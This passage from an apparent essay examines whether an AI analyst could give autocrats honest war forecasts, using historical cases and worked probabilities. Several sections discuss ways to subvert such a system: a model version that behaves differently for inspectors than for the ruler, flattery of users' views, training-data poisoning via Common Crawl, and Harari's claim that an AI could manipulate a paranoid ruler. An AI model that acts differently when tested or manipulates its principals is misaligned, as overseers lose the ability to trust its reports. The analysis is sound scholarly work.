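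Jost's case studies suggest that leaders could have avoided mistakes by using what their officials already knew. Mastro makes the more basic objection that officials often have incomplete information too. She cites Erik Gartzke's argument that war involves too many variables for any leader or bureaucracy to consider adequately. She also cites Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders judge an adversary's intentions largely by personal impressions, such as those from face-to-face meetings, while intelligence organisations concentrate on material capabilities. An AI analyst would probably resemble the intelligence organisations in this respect, so a ruler who has met his adversary may well think he has information that the AI lacks.

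If Jost is right, though, an AI system that reads every department's reports could do part of what integrated institutions do, because it could detect when two departments' reports disagree. But it would not give the diplomat in the room a chance to argue.

### The American judgement on Iraqi weapons

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American investigators found no significant stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

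No American analyst risked prison or death by disagreeing, and some did disagree. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Experts at the Department of Energy doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium. UN inspectors, who had returned in November 2002, reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The American government therefore had open internal dissent and an independent outside source, which is more than Saddam had, but it still got the central question wrong.

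A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about these weapons. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed their conclusions. Critics reply that nobody had to apply pressure, because everyone in Washington knew what the White House expected. Either way, much of the error came from a shared assumption that Iraq, which had hidden weapons before, was still hiding them. Analysts therefore read missing evidence as a sign of more hiding, much as Stalin had read further warnings as a sign of more deception. RUSI mentions Iraq as an example of the downside of making intelligence assessments an open part of policy debate.

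An AI analyst might have noticed how much of the case for mobile biological laboratories depended on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. That alone would have been useful. But the AI would also have read a decade of accurate reports about Iraqi lies, and it would probably not have concluded from them that Saddam was now telling the truth. It would more likely have given the same answer as the human analysts, but with less confidence.

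### Whether better information would prevent wars

Even a ruler who hears and believes the truth may still go to war. The ruler in the earlier example gains 100 points from victory and loses 100 from defeat. His advisers tell him that an attack has a 90% chance of success, which would make it worth 80 points on average. The true chance is 40%, which makes it worth −20. With these payoffs, he calls the attack off if he learns the true chance.

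This hopeful case has a little experimental support. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* describes simulated war games in which the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. It also notes that if both sides think their technology is superior, one of them must be wrong. If both knew the truth, the weaker side might give way, which would avoid a war, though the resulting peace might not be fair.

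But learning his true chance of winning stops a ruler only if that chance is too low to make attacking worthwhile. If it were 60%, he would still attack. The ruler who would survive a defeat and lose only 30 points would attack even with a 40% chance, because he would gain 22 points on average. Rulers who are told the least truth may also be the least likely to be restrained by it.

He may instead use the truth to attack more effectively. Suppose a year of preparation would lose him 15 points but raise his chance of success from 40% to 75%. The postponed attack is then worth 35 points, so he repairs his trucks, trains his men and invades a year later. In 2022 an honest report on Russian logistics and Ukrainian morale could have led Putin to abandon the invasion, or to mobilise far more troops before starting it. The delay would also have given Ukraine and its allies time to prepare, but a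 country under attack can still be better off if its enemy is misinformed.

Accurate analysis is most dangerous when it shows a ruler that he is getting weaker. Suppose his chance of winning today is 45%, so that attacking is worth −10, and he thinks there is a 70% chance that his rival will force a war on him within five years. If he believes his strength will hold, waiting is worth −7, so he waits. Then an accurate analyst tells him that in five years his chance of winning will be only 20%. A war at that point would be worth −60, so waiting is worth −42 and attacking now is the better choice.

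This result depends on what he believes about his rival. If he thought the chance of a later war was below about one in six, he would still wait. An AI system that measured military strength accurately but assumed the enemy was hostile, as VRYAN did, could therefore make war more likely than a less accurate one would. The Soviet leaders did not attack when their score fell, but they faced nuclear retaliation, which made striking first far worse than in this example.

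Japan had no such deterrent to consider in 1941. That August, a government research institute simulated a war with the United States and told the cabinet that Japan would lose. An American oil embargo had just begun. Japan's leaders knew their navy would have less fuel every month they waited, and they attacked in December.

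## Whether a ruler could obtain an honest AI channel and keep it honest

Suppose a ruler wants to know the odds and orders an AI system to check his analysts' work. The invented example of the timid analyst, whose all-clear lowers the estimated risk of failure only from 30% to about 28%, shows what the ruler could gain. The AI system is as accurate as the analyst, warning of 90% of coming failures and wrongly warning about 10% of sound plans, but it works from separate evidence and all its warnings reach the ruler.

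| After the analyst's all-clear | Risk that the plan fails |
|---|---|
| The ruler hears nothing more | about 28% |
| The AI also gives an all-clear | about 4% |
| The AI gives a warning | about 78% |
| The AI gives a warning, but the ruler thinks it warns about half of all sound plans | about 41% |
| The AI has read only the reports that the analyst let through | about 28% |

The odds of failure after the analyst's all-clear are about 0.39 to 1. The system is nine times as likely to warn about a bad plan as about a sound one, so its warning raises the odds to about 3.5 to 1, or a 78% chance of failure. If the ruler believes that it warns about half of all sound plans, the same warning multiplies the odds by only 1.8. In the last row, the AI and the analyst share the same softened evidence, so the AI's agreement adds nothing.

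An official who dislikes the system can undermine it without switching it off, by convincing the ruler that it gives too many false alarms. Suppose this lowers the ruler's estimate of the chance of defeat from 78% to 41%. If he would gain as much from victory as he would lose from defeat, he will now go ahead with an attack he would have called off.

### Evidence the courtiers do not control

The system needs evidence that the ruler's officials can't edit. About a foreign country, it can get some of this from satellite images, prices and newspapers. About his own army, it needs raw records, such as fuel deliveries and repair orders, straight from the depots. Officials would probably give a respectable reason for withholding them. A defence minister can object, correctly, that collecting every depot's records in one computer would let a spy steal them all at once. He can offer the quarterly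 readiness summaries instead, which his own staff write.

Officers would also adapt to whatever the system measures. Anastasopoulos and Lian apply to surveillance Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If commanders learn that the system treats fuel use as a sign of working vehicles, they can draw the fuel and sell it. A ruler can make this harder by changing the measures without notice and sending inspectors to start a few engines. But the inspectors have to report to him personally, or someone may keep the result from him, as Qusay Hussein did with the seventy broken vehicles.

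Even a foreign model could repeat the Kremlin's claims to a Russian president. In the interview with Truex, Molly Roberts mentions Russia's attempts to put large numbers of websites online so that they end up in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models.

### Who writes the question and who carries the answer

A busy ruler will probably leave it to an aide to type the question. The same model will give very different answers to "How likely is this operation to fail?" and "How can we finish this operation in three days?" The aide can also attach the ruler's speeches as background, and models lean towards views the user appears to hold. A ruler could guard against this by fixing a list of questions before any plan exists and making his staff use it word for word. The list might include how the plan would most probably fail and what evidence would change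 the answer.

Even then, an aide can keep asking until he gets the answer he wants, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If each run has an independent 10% chance of producing no warning about a bad plan, an aide who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one all-clear. He can then forward that genuine answer unedited.

A system that reads everything also produces more than a ruler can read. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the same problem in surveillance, where alerts pile up if humans have to verify them. In a ruler's court, whoever sorts the alerts does the job the analyst used to do, and can turn a 78% risk of failure into "some challenges remain". To catch this, the ruler would have to read some of the system's original answers himself, without telling his staff in advance which ones.

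### Checks against outcomes

A ruler can find out how good the system is only by comparing its forecasts with what happened. He faces too few wars for that, but he could ask for hundreds of small forecasts a year, such as whether a named regiment will get 50 trucks started on Monday. Suppose the system must get at least 60 of 100 yes-or-no forecasts right to pass. A system that guessed at random would pass about 3% of the time, while one that is right 70% of the time would fail only about 1% of the time. Courtiers could get around this test by leaving the small forecasts alone and interfering only with the one about the war.

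It is hard for a ruler to judge how accurate the warnings are if he obeys them. In the example, the system warns about 340 of every 1,000 plans, and 70 of those are sound. If he cancels all 340, he never learns that 70 were sound, so he can't refute an official who claims that the system warns about half of all sound plans. The number of warnings would help him check that claim only if he already knew how many of his plans were bad. He could test the system on old plans, but the officials who keep the archive would choose which ones.

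If the ruler ignores the system's warnings, about one in five of the plans it warned against will succeed anyway, and the system's enemies will remind him of each success. A few may be enough to make him trust the system less. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite research on "algorithm aversion", which suggests that people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes can become less willing to defer to it.

Somebody also has to be free to point out that a forecast was wrong. The historian Harari, in *Why advanced societies fall for mass delusion*, argues that dictatorships have no mechanism for correcting the ruler's mistakes, and would have none for correcting an AI's. A ruler could set up an office to correct the AI, but he might hesitate because institutions that can regulate it could also limit his own power, according to SuperSummary's study guide to Harari's book *Nexus*.

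### The engineers' careers

All these precautions depend on people. Unlike the software, the engineers who maintain it have careers to lose, so the analyst's fear may pass to them. If the model predicts that the leader's offensive will fail, he may believe it and be angry with the people who brought him the forecast, or disbelieve it and ask who tampered with the model.

An engineer in that position can weaken the system without forging anything, by raising the threshold at which it issues a warning. Suppose this cuts false alarms from 10% of sound plans to 2%, but also cuts the share of failures the system catches from 90% to 45%. At the example's 30% failure rate, its warnings are then right 91% of the time instead of 79%, which he can report as an improvement. But if the ruler has no other advice, the chance that a plan fails after the system clears it rises from 4.5% to 19%.

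An engineer who changes a threshold or a system prompt can slant every report at once, while an analyst can slant only the reports he handles. Testing may not expose the engineer. Free Systems' *The Dictatorship Eval* argues that the head of an AI company who can change a model at will may have tremendous power, but that nobody would discover this by questioning the public version. A ruler's engineers could likewise give inspectors an honest version and the ruler a different one. Volkswagen did something like this with its diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

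A technical check can catch some of this. A *cryptographic hash* is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one of a model's parameters will almost certainly change the code. The ruler could keep the code for the approved version in his desk and have two rival services recompute it every month. If the codes matched, he would know that nobody had altered the file. But the check doesn't cover the instructions and documents that go in with each question. And if the model is never updated, it will gradually go out of date.

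He could also look for engineers who are harder to frighten. *Putin's 'yes men'*, an article about research on flattery among Russian officials, reports that officials who have had other career paths are less likely to flatter openly. Good engineers usually have alternatives, often abroad. But a ruler who prefers loyal advisers to able ones may see that independence as a reason not to hire them.

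AI still has an advantage, because protecting five engineers is easier than making five thousand officials honest. The ruler could promise never to punish the engineers for a forecast, and publicly keep that promise when a forecast annoys him. But they would have to trust him before he had shown that he would keep it, and they might have reason not to. In 1982, Saddam Hussein reportedly invited his ministers to speak candidly, then had his health minister killed for suggesting that he step down temporarily.

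### A ruler alone with several models

For some questions, the ruler can do without the engineers. He can run open-weight models from three countries on an offline laptop and type the question himself in private. Nobody else chooses the wording, summarises the answer or knows that he asked. A courtier who wanted to mislead him would have to tamper with all three models, because the ruler might notice if one disagreed with the others.

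The laptop would be especially useful for secret plans like Putin's, because a ruler could ask what was wrong with his plan without telling any official that it existed.

Comparing models is more informative when they make different mistakes. If three systems with independent errors all warn against the plan in the example, the estimated risk rises above 99%. If the three always err together, their warnings are no more informative than one, and the estimate is 78%. Real models are probably somewhere in between, because companies in different countries train on much of the same web text but work under different political pressures. Comparing their answers is therefore most likely to expose omissions that one government has imposed.

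The laptop's main weakness is missing information. An offline model has no news from after its training, and no information about the condition of the ruler's tanks unless somebody supplies the files. For those, he would again depend on the depots and the defence minister. A foreign company's online model would have better information about the world, but the company might keep a record of a head of state's questions about an invasion. It could also cut off his access, as Jennifer Pan points out in the interview with Truex.

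The ruler also has no aide to keep his own views out of his questions, and models agree more readily with users who seem closed to disagreement. If all three models warn him and he keeps rephrasing the question until one agrees with him, he misleads himself the same way the dishonest aide misled him by asking 20 times.

Officials who find out about the laptop can dismiss it as foreign. An adviser in Moscow could say that an American model repeats American views, and he would be partly right, because models pick up a slant from their training text. A domestic model avoids that charge, but the ruler would again have to rely on domestic engineers. The adviser can also raise doubts about a model without showing that any particular answer is wrong. Pan describes to Truex a theoretical paper about political interests that fund the media. It predicts that even a fully rational person will learn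 less when he is unsure which sources he can learn from. The ruler whose estimate rises only to 41% is in that position.

Consulting a model in private therefore works best when public evidence can answer the ruler's question, such as whether the people of a neighbouring country would put up with an occupation. Saddam and Putin already had foreign news on such subjects. A model would add private criticism of the particular plan, and it has no post or faction to protect. To learn the state of his own forces, the ruler still depends on the people with the most to hide.

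### Harari's two arguments

Harari thinks AI threatens dictators themselves, partly because they can't intimidate it. In GZERO Media's 2024 interview *Why the world isn't fair*, he calls fear the most effective tool of every dictator in history and says nobody can send an AI to the Gulag or kill its family if it starts to contradict the party line.

His book *Nexus* (2024) adds that computers handle official doublespeak badly. Russia's constitution, for example, guarantees freedom of speech and prohibits censorship. Russians know better than to rely on this, but a chatbot that took the text literally might criticise the government for breaking it. This literalness could be useful to a ruler who wants candour, but it would also make the system misread the reports it analysed. It would record "mixed" morale as average, for example, where an experienced staff officer may know that it means bad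 morale.

So far, models seem to learn doublespeak quite well, as Llama 2 did from scripted Chinese news. Seeing through it is a different skill, but a developer could probably teach it by training a model on old reports paired with what inspectors later found. Chinese citizens can do something similar, according to Truex, who cites an unpublished paper of his. He says they understand that the *People's Daily* is a propaganda outlet and can allow for its bias.

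In answer to Harari's question about terror, a regime does not need to frighten a model if it can frighten the engineers who can retrain it.

Harari's other argument is that a ruler who relies on one system can become its puppet, or the puppet of whoever controls it. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he observes that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, while powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. When one person holds all the power, controlling him is enough to control the empire. Harari says that for an AI, learning to manipulate a paranoid autocrat would be "like stealing candy from a baby". He has also said that the only thing missing for an algorithmic takeover is enough trust in the algorithm among the people higher up. An honest channel needs the same trust, because its warnings are of little use unless the ruler trusts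 it, but the more he trusts it, the more a courtier gains by capturing it.

The comparison with a baby is too strong. Even Tariq Aziz, whom Saddam trusted, could not change his mind about America. But while it is hard to talk suspicious rulers out of their beliefs, it may be easy to strengthen those beliefs. A security chief who controlled the system could use it to confirm the ruler's doubts about a rival general, even if the AI had no ambitions of its own.

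Several models and a few independent informants make it harder for one person to manipulate a ruler, but he still has to judge which of them is right. The emperor Tiberius left Rome in AD 26 and settled on Capri, while Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of what reached him. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia got a letter to him that accused Sejanus of plotting, and Sejanus was dead by the end of AD 31. Historians still dispute whether the plot existed, so the letter may have freed Tiberius from one manipulator or helped others manipulate him.

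### Whether a ruler would want to know

A ruler may not want an honest channel. *Putin's 'yes men'* reports that sycophantic officials stay in office longer and are more likely to be promoted. The research concerns public praise, which a ruler could reward while asking for the truth in private, and loyal officials may keep their jobs for reasons unrelated to their speeches. But an official who sees flatterers promoted has little reason to think the ruler wants honesty in private.

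Written warnings can also be used against the ruler later. In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev told a closed session of the Communist Party congress that Stalin had ignored warnings of the German attack, and he quoted messages from Soviet officials in Berlin and London. Stalin had been dead for three years, but several of his old colleagues were Khrushchev's rivals, and the warnings could still damage them. A living ruler has more to fear from such records. An adviser can warn him in person without leaving a record, but a computer system normally logs the question, the answer and the date. A general who privately expects defeat could show the log to colleagues he hopes to recruit for a coup, and they would find it more convincing than his opinion alone.

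Ignorance is also useful to a ruler after a defeat, because he can blame the officials who should have warned him. If a log contained an AI's warning of a 78% risk of failure, he would have to explain why he went ahead.

A ruler could forbid the system to keep a log, but then nobody could compare its forecasts with what happened, and he would lose the best way of finding out whether someone had tampered with the system. Keeping the only copy of the log in his own safe would protect him from most rivals, but he would have to score the forecasts himself, and few rulers are likely to keep that up for long.

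A ruler has less reason to avoid the truth when the bad news is about somebody else. He might well pay for an honest AI to watch his subordinates, because he can punish someone if it reports that a governor is stealing or that a regiment's trucks won't start. He is less likely to want a forecast that his own war will fail, since he would have nobody else to blame. Saddam Hussein made roughly this distinction, since he could accept bad news about his air force but not about his war over Kuwait.
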